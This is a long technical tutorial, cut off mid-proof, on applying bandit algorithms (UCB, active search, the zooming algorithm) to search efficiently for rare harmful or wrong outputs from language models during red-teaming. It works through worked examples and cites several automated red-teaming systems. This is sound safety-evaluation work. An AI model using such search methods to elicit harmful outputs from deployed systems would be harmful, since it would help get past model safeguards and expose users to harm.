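# Lipschitz and zooming bandits for finding rare AI model failures on a fixed red-teaming budget

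## Red-teaming on a budget, and what bandit algorithms are

Lipschitz bandits are search methods for problems with far more options than anyone can try. They assume that similar options have similar payoffs, so trying one option gives weak evidence about those near it. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2008) introduced one such method, the zooming algorithm, which concentrates its trials in regions where results so far look promising. Red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that make an AI model behave badly, looks like a natural use for it. The options are prompts, there are more of them than any tester can send, and if one prompt makes the model fail, similar prompts may well do the same.

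### The loop and what it costs

In a red-teaming campaign, a tester repeatedly sends prompts to the model under test, called the target model, and a judge labels each response as a failure or not. The judge may be a person or a program, often a second language model with written criteria. What counts as a failure depends on the campaign, and could be dangerous instructions or invented facts. In an adaptive campaign, the tester uses the labels to help choose the next prompt, while in a simple one the tester works through a list regardless of the labels.

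Each pass through the loop makes one call to the target and one to the judge, and sampling the same prompt repeatedly multiplies both. Providers bill for these calls by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that in short, single-turn tests, each call to the target used about 600 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and each judgement used about 800 and 100. Judging therefore took about as many tokens as producing the responses. Testing 225 prompts cost about $0.06 per model at three samples per prompt and about $0.95 at fifty.

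Those sums are so small that a tester can afford a lot of brute-force testing. The budget becomes a constraint when the target is expensive to run, when each test is a long task with many steps, or when a person judges the responses. In these cases a fixed budget buys a fixed number of judged responses, which the tester has to divide between new prompts and repeats of old ones.

### Failure probability

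Repeating a prompt matters because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The failure probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure, with the model, its settings and the judge held fixed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability.

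A tester has to estimate p(x) from sampled responses, each scored 1 (failure) or 0 (no failure). If p(x) is 0.05, a single test returns 0 nineteen times out of twenty, and the prompt looks the same as one that never fails. At that rate, fifty samples give an estimate with a standard error of about three percentage points, which is enough to tell a 5% failure rate from 50% but hardly enough to tell 5% from 1%.

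Broadwater's study shows how much the fixed conditions matter. The first phase repeatedly sampled responses to a set of safety-related prompts from Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open-weight model, at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model should pick the most likely token every time. The average failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. These are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether many prompts failed occasionally or a few failed nearly always.

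The upward trend did not appear in the second phase, which used about 90 other prompts and four models. Three of the models, including Gemma, had roughly stable rates between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%. The judge's criteria made a larger difference than temperature did. The same Gemma responses at temperature 0 had a failure rate of 5.4% when only harmful content counted as a failure, and 19.5% when the absence of an explicit refusal counted too. Changing the judge partway through a search therefore changes the function being searched.

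### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because few prompts trigger it or because many prompts each trigger it rarely, and a count of failures does not distinguish the two cases. If 20 prompts in a pool of 10,000 fail half the time and the rest never fail, a randomly chosen prompt, sampled once, produces a failure with probability 20/10,000 × 0.5, or one in a thousand. The probability is the same if every prompt in the pool fails once in a thousand responses.

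In the first pool, failures are rare in space, meaning that only a small share of prompts fail, but those prompts fail often. A bad prompt is hard to find but easy to confirm, since five more samples of it will include at least one more failure 97% of the time. In the second pool, failures are rare per draw, meaning that each prompt fails in only a small share of its sampled responses. A hundred samples of any one prompt will include no failures about 90% of the time. All prompts in this pool are equally likely to fail, so even a perfect search strategy would do no better than choosing prompts at random.

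Real models combine the two. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests that weren't worded to get around safety training. When the researchers generated one response per request, always choosing the most likely token, Olmo-3-7B answered harmfully to 0.3% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6%. When they drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose to 17.9% for Olmo and 74.0% for Llama.

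Errors by the judge could inflate these numbers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would, over 10,000 judgements per request, mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm even if every response were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that this judge erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

Small tests almost always miss such failures. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) started with harmful prompts with which Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 attempts, then split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. A test of ordinary size would have shown no failures in either group.

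After release, the number of attempts is even larger. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had just over 700 million weekly users. By November 2026, an OpenAI product head put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's Chinese news item *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. At the same rate, 2.5 billion messages would produce 2,500 a day. The true number for any particular hazard would be lower, because most messages have nothing to do with it.

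Jones and colleagues separate two measures of risk that fit this distinction. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among a set of queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. For a thousand random queries, the two imaginary pools have the same aggregate risk, about 63%, but the worst prompt has a failure probability of 0.5 in the first pool and 0.001 in the second. Adaptive search is a way to find the worst prompts, so it can help only when some prompts are much worse than others.

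### Distance between prompts

To favour the neighbours of a failing prompt, a program needs to measure how close prompts are to each other. It can do this by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or more, that a separate model computes from a prompt's text to represent it. Suppose for illustration that each list had only two numbers, and that three prompts had the embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). The straight-line distance is about 0.14 between the first two and about 1.06 between the first and the third, so the first two prompts are neighbours and the third is far away.

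Developers train embedding models to place sentences with similar meanings at nearby points. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) relies on this property to choose which language model should handle each part of a task, and assumes that a small change in a prompt's meaning will not greatly change the payoff. That may be reasonable for ordinary task performance, but red-teaming needs prompts with similar meanings to *fail* at similar rates, which embedding training does not ensure. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

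### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The other ingredient is a rule for deciding what to try next. The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds T. In each round it picks one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given.

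In red-teaming, an arm is a prompt and a round is one judged response. The reward is 1 if the judge labels the response a failure and 0 otherwise, so the long-run average reward for prompt x is p(x). The algorithm is therefore rewarded for finding behavior that the developer wants to prevent.

The difficulty is to balance exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them, against exploitation, which means playing the arm that looks best so far. A tester who only exploits may settle on a mediocre prompt after one lucky hit. One who only explores will keep spending queries on prompts that have already proved safe. Regret measures the cost of getting this balance wrong. It is the expected payoff lost by not always playing the best arm:

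R(T) = T × p(best) − [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_T)]

Here p(best) is the highest failure probability among the arms, and x₁ to x_T are the prompts that the algorithm chose in each round.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, is a common way to keep regret low. It tries the arm whose average reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. The UCB1 version first tries each arm once. It then scores each arm by its average reward plus a confidence radius, which is the margin of error around that average, and tries the arm with the highest score. Slivkins sets the radius at √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the arm has been tried. The radius shrinks as n grows, so an arm can score highly because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been tried.

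Take three prompts and a budget of T = 1,000 queries, and suppose that the first 200 have gone as follows.

| Prompt | Queries | Failures | Average | Confidence radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The next query goes to A. If A then gives a short run of safe responses, its bound will drop below C's. The algorithm will then return to C, despite its having the worst record of the three, because 40 samples are too few to rule out that C is the best. If the averages in the table equal the true probabilities, regret so far is 50 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.25 = 20 failures. Splitting the 200 queries equally among the three prompts would have given a regret of 30.

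Practitioners often use a smaller radius. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that chooses tests using UCB with a radius of c√(ln(t+1)/n), where t is the current round and c is 1 by default. For prompt C after 200 rounds, this radius is 0.36 instead of 0.59. With a smaller radius, the algorithm commits to the leading arm sooner but is more likely to abandon a good arm after unlucky results.

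The example also shows why plain UCB is poorly suited to finding rare failures. It starts by trying every arm once, so with 10,000 prompts and 1,000 queries the budget runs out before the algorithm has made an informed choice, and it does no better than random sampling. The confidence radius also shrinks slowly. Reducing it to 0.01 for one prompt would take about 138,000 samples, with T kept at 1,000 in the formula. The formula has to hold for every possible reward distribution between 0 and 1, which makes it very conservative for small probabilities. Even a refined formula would not remove the need for the opening pass, because an algorithm that treats prompts as unrelated has to test each one.

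### Whether similarity can save queries

Suppose we have a distance that measures how similar two prompts are, and similar prompts fail at similar rates. A result at one prompt can then be evidence about nearby prompts that nobody has tested. Can a UCB-style search use this evidence to find rare failures with far fewer queries than random sampling?

Searches in December 2026 found no use of the zooming algorithm to red-team a language model, so the evidence has to come from related methods. There is plenty of work that combines bandits and language models. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) selected more than 100 papers on the combination for *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*.

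Several of these use a bandit to choose from a short list of attack strategies, without using any measure of distance between them. *Red-Bandit* (2025) treats attack styles as arms, and its advantage over a rival method depends on having enough queries to explore them. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a competition entry with a limited number of interactions. In one of its comparisons, attacks succeeded about equally often whether they were chosen by UCB (83%) or by simple rotation (82%).

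Two more recent systems come closer, because they use results from some texts to predict results for similar ones. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a bandit that predicts success from embeddings. The random sampler it replaces cannot favour combinations that resemble an earlier success, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. *ProEval* (2026) looks for failures with Gaussian processes, which predict values at untested points from nearby results. Good results from either system would support the idea that failures cluster among similar prompts, but they would be weaker evidence for the zooming algorithm, which learns no predictive model and relies on the distances alone.

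## Deciding what counts as an arm, a reward and a success

Running a bandit algorithm on a target model requires defining the arms, the numerical reward returned after each play, and the goal of the search. The basic theory leaves these choices open, and changing the goal can change whether the same thousand queries look excellent or worthless.

### Arms

The most direct choice is to treat each prompt as an arm, as in the UCB example, and assume nothing about how prompts relate to each other. The drawback is the number of arms. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which looks for failures in models that predict how an environment will change, searches a pool of 12,016 candidates. Pools built by combining parts are far larger. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* has over 8 trillion arms when each prompt combines two attack tactics. That is too many to score before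 every query, so the system draws 500 at random each time and the bandit chooses among those.

A tester can instead divide the embedding space into regions and make each region an arm. Playing the arm means sending a random prompt from the region, so its mean reward is the region's average failure probability. The earlier pool has 10,000 prompts, 20 of which fail half the time, and a tester could divide it into 100 regions of 100 prompts each. If all 20 share a region, that region averages 0.10 and the others average zero, a difference a bandit can detect. If the 20 are in different regions, the best arms average only 0.005. Failures are then rare per draw, about one in 200 even on the best arms, although each of the 20 prompts fails half the time when sent.

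Topics are regions with readable names, and a campaign might have a few dozen. Using them as arms assumes that the subject of a prompt predicts whether the model fails on it. *RedTWIZ* and *Red-Bandit* use attack styles instead, which reduces the number of arms to a handful and assumes that the manner of asking matters more than the request. A small set of arms is quick to explore, but each arm's reward is an average over many different prompts. If a style works on only one request in ten thousand, its average reward is close to zero and the algorithm will soon choose it only rarely.

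### Rewards

With the binary reward used so far, 500 queries without a failure give 500 zeros. The tester has learned that the tested prompts probably don't fail often, and perhaps that their close neighbours don't either, but has no sign of where failures might be.

A graded reward can guide the search before any prompt has failed outright. If the judge scores severity from 0 to 1, a flat refusal might get 0 and a refusal that gives away some harmful detail might get 0.3, so the search can move towards the prompt that produced the second response. This works only if scores rise as prompts get closer to causing a real failure, and they may not. Suppose prompt A always scores 0.4, while prompt B scores 0 in 95% of its responses and 1 in the rest. If a failure means a score of at least 0.8, only B ever fails, but its average is 0.05, so an algorithm that maximises the average score will favour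 A.

With graded scores, the comparison between searches also depends on how success is measured. *Where World Models Break* compares random search with GP-UCB, which applies the UCB rule to the predictions of a Gaussian process, and with its own method, BasinLens, using 64 queries per run. Random search reached a failure score of 1.60 in 10.9% of runs, GP-UCB in 40.6% and BasinLens in 54.7%. Their average best scores were much closer together, at 1.512, 1.547 and 1.572. The adaptive methods look several times better than random search by the first measure and about 2–4% better by the second. The lead of BasinLens over GP-UCB is statistically significant for the average best score (p = 0.0027) but not for the 1.60 threshold (p = 0.061).

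### Six goals

Let x₁ to x_T be the prompts a search tries, and let y_t be 1 if query t produces a failure and 0 otherwise. A tester with a pool of N prompts might want any of the following.

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total failures | Maximise y₁ + … + y_T, or equivalently in expectation, minimise regret R(T) |
| First failure | Minimise τ, the smallest t with y_t = 1 |
| Distinct failures | Maximise the number of different prompts x_t with y_t = 1 |
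| Worst prompt | Minimise p(best) − p(x̂), where x̂ is the prompt the search names at the end |
| Average failure rate | Minimise (estimate − p̄)², where p̄ = [p(1) + … + p(N)] / N over the whole pool |
| Proof that no prompt exceeds a threshold γ | Declare that every p(x) < γ, with probability at most δ of doing so wrongly |

Most of these goals have their own literature. *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (2012) treats finding the first failure as a search for one atypical population among many, and counts the samples needed both to find it and to confirm it. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, call the worst-prompt formula simple regret, because it depends only on the final recommendation. The task is usually called best-arm identification. One standard algorithm for it, Successive Rejects, takes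 one fewer phase than there are arms (*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012), so it could not finish with 10,000 prompts and 1,000 queries.

A tester can also define success by a threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares finding the best arms to a contest and finding every arm above a threshold to an exam. Checking whether *any* arm crosses the threshold is easier, but the best way to sample depends on the answer. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, proved this for the lowest mean, and the result carries over to the highest by symmetry. If some arm crosses the threshold, the ideal strategy puts nearly all its samples on the most extreme arm. If none does, it has to sample every arm, especially those closest to the threshold, so showing that no arm crosses takes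 many more samples.

### One log, six scores

Imagine a pool of 10,000 prompts. One group of 80 similar prompts fails 40% of the time, another group of 20 fails 90% of the time, and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. A tester with 1,000 queries sends random prompts, and the first failure comes at query 200, from a prompt in the larger group. Here are four ways to spend the other 800 queries:

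- Repeat: send the failing prompt 800 more times.
- Spread: look for similar prompts and for new groups, never sending a prompt twice. This search finds both groups.
- Retest: send 600 more random prompts, which produce three more failures, then sample each of the four failing prompts 50 more times.
- Random: send 800 more random prompts.

The table gives typical results. Where several prompts tie as the worst, the search names one of them at random.

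| Goal | Repeat | Spread | Retest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 321 | 50 | 109 | 5 |
| First failure | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Distinct failures | 1 | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| Worst prompt: shortfall from 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average rate: failures ÷ queries | 32.1% | 5.0% | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| No prompt above 0.2 | Disproved | Disproved | Disproved | Undecided |

Repeat finds the most failures in total, but it identifies only one failing prompt, which isn't among the worst. Spread finds the most distinct failures, but its results don't show which of its 50 prompts is worst, because each was tried once and failed. Retest finds a prompt from the worst group. Only Random gives a sound estimate of the average rate from its whole log, though Retest could also give one from its 800 random queries alone. The time to the first failure doesn't distinguish the four.

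In the last row, Repeat and Retest can show that at least one prompt has a failure probability above 0.2 because they sampled single prompts enough times. Spread has to pool its results across similar prompts, but 18 failures from 20 such prompts would be nearly impossible if none had a failure probability above 0.2. Kaufmann and colleagues use the same idea in a stopping rule that combines evidence from several arms. None of the four searches could have proved that every prompt was below 0.2, even if nothing had failed, because at least 9,000 prompts remain untested.

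Published comparisons often report just one such row. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) searches for cases where a meeting assistant gives an answer that the transcript does not support, and compares search designs by their finding rate over 200 probes. Averaged over five transcripts, the rate was 7.1% for the full search and 4.5% for a fixed bank of questions, or about 14 findings against 9. The finding rate alone doesn't show how many distinct problems those 14 findings represent.

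### Why regret suits rare failures badly

Bandit theory mostly provides upper limits on regret, and for rare failures these limits can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the best prompt causes a failure with probability 0.001 and the budget is 10,000 queries. Playing that prompt every time would produce 10 failures on average, so a search that finds nothing has a regret of at most 10. A guarantee of order √T allows a regret of about 100, so even a search that finds nothing satisfies it.

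Actual guarantees are looser still. Slivkins proves that the regret of UCB1 with K arms is at most of order √(KT ln T), which is about 960 for ten arms, ignoring constants. This bound falls below the regret of a search that finds nothing only when T reaches nearly 200 million. Another bound for UCB1 grows only with ln T, but it is inversely proportional to the gaps between the best arm and the others. If nine of the ten arms never fail, each gap is 0.001 and the bound is about 83,000.

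Some regret bounds are tighter when rewards are small. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021) adapts an algorithm so that its regret scales with the total reward of the best policy, for uses such as advertising, where well under 1% of people click. If such a bound had the form √(K × best total reward), ten arms and a best total reward of 10 would give √(10 × 10) = 10, which is the regret of finding nothing. The tighter bound therefore helps a lot but still doesn't guarantee finding anything at this budget.

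Regret is also the wrong measure here. Bubeck and colleagues contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease, where every patient on a worse treatment suffers, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the product eventually sold matters. Red-teaming is closer to the cosmetic tests, because a query that finds nothing uses about as much of the budget as one that finds a failure, and the value lies in what the tester knows at the end. Keeping regret low can also conflict with making a good final recommendation. An algorithm with low regret samples poor arms so seldom that it is slow to correct a mistake about which arm is best. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, the stronger an algorithm's regret guarantee, the weaker the guarantee it can give on its final recommendation. With small or moderate budgets, they find that low-regret strategies can still make the better recommendation.

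A simple fix is to stop rewarding repeated successes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* puts every successful combination on a blocklist, so the bandit has to look for new combinations similar to those that worked.

### Active search

Active search rules out repeats by definition. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) starts from a finite pool in which an unknown subset of items are targets. Each query reveals whether one item is a target, and the score is the number of targets found within the budget. The paper also covers surveying, which matches the average-rate goal because it chooses queries to reduce uncertainty about how many targets the pool holds. In red-teaming, the items are prompts and the targets are prompts that fail. Active search fits well when failing prompts fail nearly every time. If they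 fail half the time, one query per prompt misses half of them.

The method needs a probability model that gives each untested item's chance of being a target, given the results so far. With one query left, the best choice is the item with the highest chance. With more left, it can be better to choose a less likely item whose result would reveal something about others. Suppose two prompts are so alike that either both fail or neither does, with probability 0.3, and a third, unrelated prompt fails with probability 0.4. A greedy search with two queries tries the third prompt and then one of the pair, and finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures on average. A search that looks ahead starts with one of the pair. If that prompt fails, the search tries the other, which is certain to fail too. If it doesn't, the search tries the third prompt. This finds 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures on average.

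Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of cases to consider grows as (2n)^ℓ for n untested items and ℓ steps. With 10,000 prompts, three steps already means about 8 trillion cases. But Garnett and colleagues prove that on some problems, a search that looks further ahead can beat one with a shorter horizon by an arbitrarily large factor.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, proved the stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the targets that the ideal search would expect to find. The proof constructs pools in which a small set of hidden items encodes the location of a large group of targets. The ideal search has unlimited computing time and can decode the location, but a fast algorithm is very unlikely to find any of the hidden items. This is a worst case, and real prompt pools are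 presumably not built this way. But the result means that any general guarantee for a fast search must rely on some assumption about how targets are arranged.

The same paper offers a practical shortcut, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS). It scores each item as if all the remaining queries would follow in a single batch:

score(x) = Pr(x is a target) + expected sum of the highest remaining probabilities once x's label is known

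The sum has as many terms as there are queries left, so exploration matters a lot early on and not at all at the last query. In one experiment, the task was to find the 2,190 papers from a particular conference among 39,788 computer science papers. With 500 queries, ENS found 189 on average and a search looking two steps ahead found 155, while random selection would find about 28. ENS was behind most of the other methods for the first 80 queries.

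These experiments provide limited evidence about rare failures. Every search began with one known target, so the results exclude the work of finding the first, and targets made up 5.5% of the papers, a high rate by red-teaming standards. In 120 drug-screening problems, where fewer than 1.5% of compounds were targets, ENS still did well, but it led two-step search by only 303 to 297 with one way of describing the compounds and 276 to 261 with another. All these tests used a nearest-neighbour probability model, which predicts an item's label from similar items, so the gains over random selection came from targets resembling each other.

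Testers often send prompts in batches to save time, but this can also reduce the number of failures they find. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that on some problems the best one-at-a-time search finds more targets than the best search in batches of b, by a factor of order b / ln T.

### Isolated errors and recurring failures

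A search that is scored by the number of distinct prompts it finds can still do well by finding fifty rewordings of one problem. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, show a similar problem with ENS, which collects too many targets from the easiest of five regions in a toy problem. To correct this, they sort targets into classes, score each class by ln(1 + m), where m is the number of targets found in it, and add up the scores. Fifty targets in one class then score 3.9, while ten in each of five classes score 12.0. The hardness result also holds for this score.

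With language models, nobody knows the classes in advance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, distinguish a failure case, which is a single input that the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. They suggest scoring a search by

U = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

where K is the number of modes found, n_k is the number of failures in mode k, and m is a cap. With m = 5, the fifty rewordings score 5, and so do five failures of any one kind.

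ProbeLLM grows a tree of test questions instead of maximising U directly. Each node is a question already asked, and a UCB rule picks which node to expand. A second language model writes a new question from that node, either a close variant or one on a fresh topic. An arm is therefore a starting point for writing questions, and its reward is the share of the resulting questions that the target gets wrong. Afterwards, ProbeLLM clusters the failures using embeddings that represent both the question and the error, because embeddings of the question alone tend to group failures by topic and mix up different causes.

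The results show that similar numbers of failures can represent very different numbers of failure modes. For Llama-3.1-8B, existing benchmarks and ProbeLLM each produced about 240 clustered failures, but the benchmark failures formed 4 clusters and ProbeLLM's formed 19. PAIR, a method that keeps revising a prompt until it works, reached a final success rate of 99% on one benchmark, but only 35% of the questions it generated produced errors, against 75% for ProbeLLM. These failures are wrong answers to questions with known solutions, and the target models failed on 31% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, so the search seldom took long to find its first failure.

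## The Lipschitz assumption and the zooming algorithm

Active search uses a probability model to exploit the resemblance between targets. Lipschitz bandits replace the model with a limit on how quickly the failure probability can change between prompts:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × dist(x, y) for every pair of prompts x and y

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in failure probability allowed per unit of distance. The two neighbouring prompts described earlier had embeddings about 0.14 apart. If L is 1 and one of them fails 60% of the time, the other must fail between 46% and 74% of the time. A third prompt was 1.06 away from the first. The permitted difference there is more than 1, so the first prompt's results don't limit the third's failure probability.

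The condition restricts where failures can be. When L is 1, a prompt within 0.1 of one that never fails can fail at most 10% of the time. If the worst prompt in a pool fails 80% of the time, every prompt within 0.3 of it must fail at least half the time. With L = 10, the same guarantee covers only prompts within 0.03. Almost any finite pool satisfies the condition for some L, because L can be set to the largest ratio, over all pairs of prompts, of the difference in failure rate to the distance between them. The assumption is useful only when L is small enough for a typical prompt to have neighbours within a distance of 1/L.

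Suppose for now that the tester knows L, though this is rarely true in practice. Multiplying every distance by L then makes the Lipschitz constant 1. Failure probabilities never differ by more than 1, so any rescaled distance above 1 can be treated as 1, and the space has a diameter of at most 1. The rest of the section uses this rescaled distance.

### A fixed grid

The simplest way to use the assumption is to test a sample of evenly spaced prompts and ignore the rest. Suppose each embedding is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester runs UCB1 on prompts spaced ε apart. This has two costs. The best prompt may lie between grid points, but some grid point is within ε of it and fails at most ε less often, so the loss over T queries is at most εT. Statisticians call this discretisation error. The other cost is the regret of UCB1 among the K grid points, which is of order √(KT ln T).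 With K about 1/ε, the total is, ignoring constants,

R(T) ≤ εT + √(T ln T / ε)

A finer grid reduces the first term and increases the second. For T = 10,000:

| Spacing ε | Arms | Discretisation error | Cost of many arms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5,000 | 430 | 5,430 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,960 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 3,030 | 3,130 |

Setting the two terms equal gives ε = (ln T / T)^(1/3), which is 0.097 here, and regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Slivkins also shows that the bound before rescaling grows as L^(1/3), so a function eight times as steep doubles the bound.

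With d numbers per embedding, a grid of spacing ε has (1/ε)^d points. The same balance then gives ε = (ln T / T)^(1/(d+2)) and regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), again with a logarithmic factor. The exponent is 2/3 for d = 1, 3/4 for d = 2 and 11/12 for d = 10. An exponent of 1 would allow a search that never improves, so the guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

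This method never uses the distances again after placing the grid. Even if early results show that failures are concentrated around 0.7, the grid stays as dense around 0.1 as it is there. *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* calls it "strikingly odd" that such a simple method achieves the best possible exponent. The zooming algorithm can do better when the failure probability follows an easier pattern.

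### The zooming algorithm

The zooming algorithm keeps a list of active prompts, which starts empty, and sends only prompts on the list. In Slivkins's version, a prompt x that has been tried n times has the confidence radius

r(x) = √(2 ln T / (n + 1))

The confidence ball of x contains every prompt within distance r(x) of x. The radius r(x) is both a margin of error in failure probability and a distance between embeddings. It can be both because distances are rescaled so that failure probability changes by at most one unit per unit of distance.

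Each round has three steps:

1. If some prompt lies outside the confidence balls of all active prompts, activate one such prompt.
2. Give each active prompt an index equal to its average reward plus 2r(x). The average counts as 0 if the prompt has not been tried.
3. Send the prompt with the highest index, judge the response, and update that prompt's average and radius.

The algorithm repeats these steps until it has used all T queries. It never removes a prompt from the list.

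The activation rule keeps a prompt y inactive while it is inside the ball of an active prompt x. Inside that ball, p(x) and p(y) differ by no more than the margin of error at x, so the estimate at x is still too imprecise for a separate estimate of y to be worth the queries. Further tries of x shrink its ball, and once y is outside every ball, it needs its own estimate. Prompts with high indices get the most tries, so their balls shrink fastest and new prompts become active mainly around them, which is why the method is called the zooming algorithm.

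The index adds the radius twice, whereas UCB1 adds it once. One radius allows for sampling error at x, and the other allows for the difference between x and any other prompt in its ball. The index is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability of every prompt in the ball.

The algorithm uses distances only to choose which prompts to activate, and it estimates p(x) from the results for x alone. Slivkins observes that results from nearby prompts could improve the estimate, but leaving them out simplifies the proof and does not appear to worsen the regret bound. In red-teaming, the algorithm therefore spends most of its budget repeating a small number of prompts.

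Checking for uncovered prompts uses no queries. In a finite pool, a program can compare each prompt's embedding with those of the active prompts. In an infinite space the check may be hard, and the theory assumes a "covering oracle" that finds an uncovered point if one exists.

Published versions differ in their constants. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*, divide the search into phases. Phase i lasts 2^i rounds, starts with an empty list, and uses the radius √(8i / (n + 1)). The 2008 paper has n + 2 in place of n + 1. Query 10,000 falls in phase 13, where 8i is 104. Slivkins's formula uses 2 ln T instead, which is 18.4 for T = 10,000. For the same number of tries, the phased radius is therefore about 2.4 times as wide. With phases, T need not be set in advance. A tester with a fixed budget knows T and can use the narrower radius.

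### The first activations by hand

Suppose again that prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, with T = 10,000. The worst prompt, at 0.7, makes the model fail 80% of the time, and the failure probability falls steadily on both sides as p(x) = 0.8 − |x − 0.7|. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every observed average equals the true failure probability.

The algorithm can start anywhere. Suppose it first activates prompt A, at position 0. A's radius is √(18.42/18) = 1.01 after 17 tries and √(18.42/19) = 0.98 after 18, so A covers the whole line until it has been tried 18 times. The first 18 queries therefore all go to A, whatever the responses are. Starting in the middle would take longer, because every point on the line is within 0.5 of a prompt at 0.5, which would cover the line until its 73rd try.

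Prompts beyond 0.98 are now uncovered, and the algorithm activates B at position 1. A new prompt has a radius of 4.29 and an index of 8.58, while A's index is 0.10 + 2 × 0.98 = 2.07. B receives the next 29 queries, which lower its index to A's. The algorithm then divides its queries between the two so that their indices fall together. B fails more often than A, so it needs a smaller radius to have the same index and therefore gets more of the queries.

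After 165 queries, 51 to A and 114 to B, there is a gap between A's ball, which ends at 0.595, and B's, which starts at 0.600. The algorithm activates C in this gap, which happens to be close to the peak, and C receives about 200 queries in a row. Continuing in the same way gives the following results, with the larger counts rounded.

| Prompt | Position | Failure probability | Activated after | Tries by query 10,000 |
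|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 queries | 120 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 18 | 520 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 165 | 2,310 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1,180 | 4,690 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2,430 | 680 |

The algorithm activates a sixth prompt after about 8,330 queries and spends the rest of the budget on it. Total regret is about 1,000, compared with 2,900 for choosing positions at random. About 70% of the queries go to C and D, the two prompts in the table that are closest to the peak.

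The algorithm also zooms slowly in this trace. It tries only two different prompts in its first 165 queries and six in its first 10,000, even though the space is one-dimensional and the peak covers all of it.

### Why the algorithm works

The proof assumes that every active prompt's average stays within its confidence radius of the true failure probability throughout the search. Slivkins proves that this holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T². Using earlier results to decide which prompts to activate doesn't bias the estimates, because whether a prompt becomes active depends only on the results for other prompts, so its own results are still a fair sample.

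Now suppose that the algorithm plays x in some round, and let x* be the best prompt, meaning the one that fails most often. Every prompt is covered, so x* lies in the confidence ball of some active prompt y. Then

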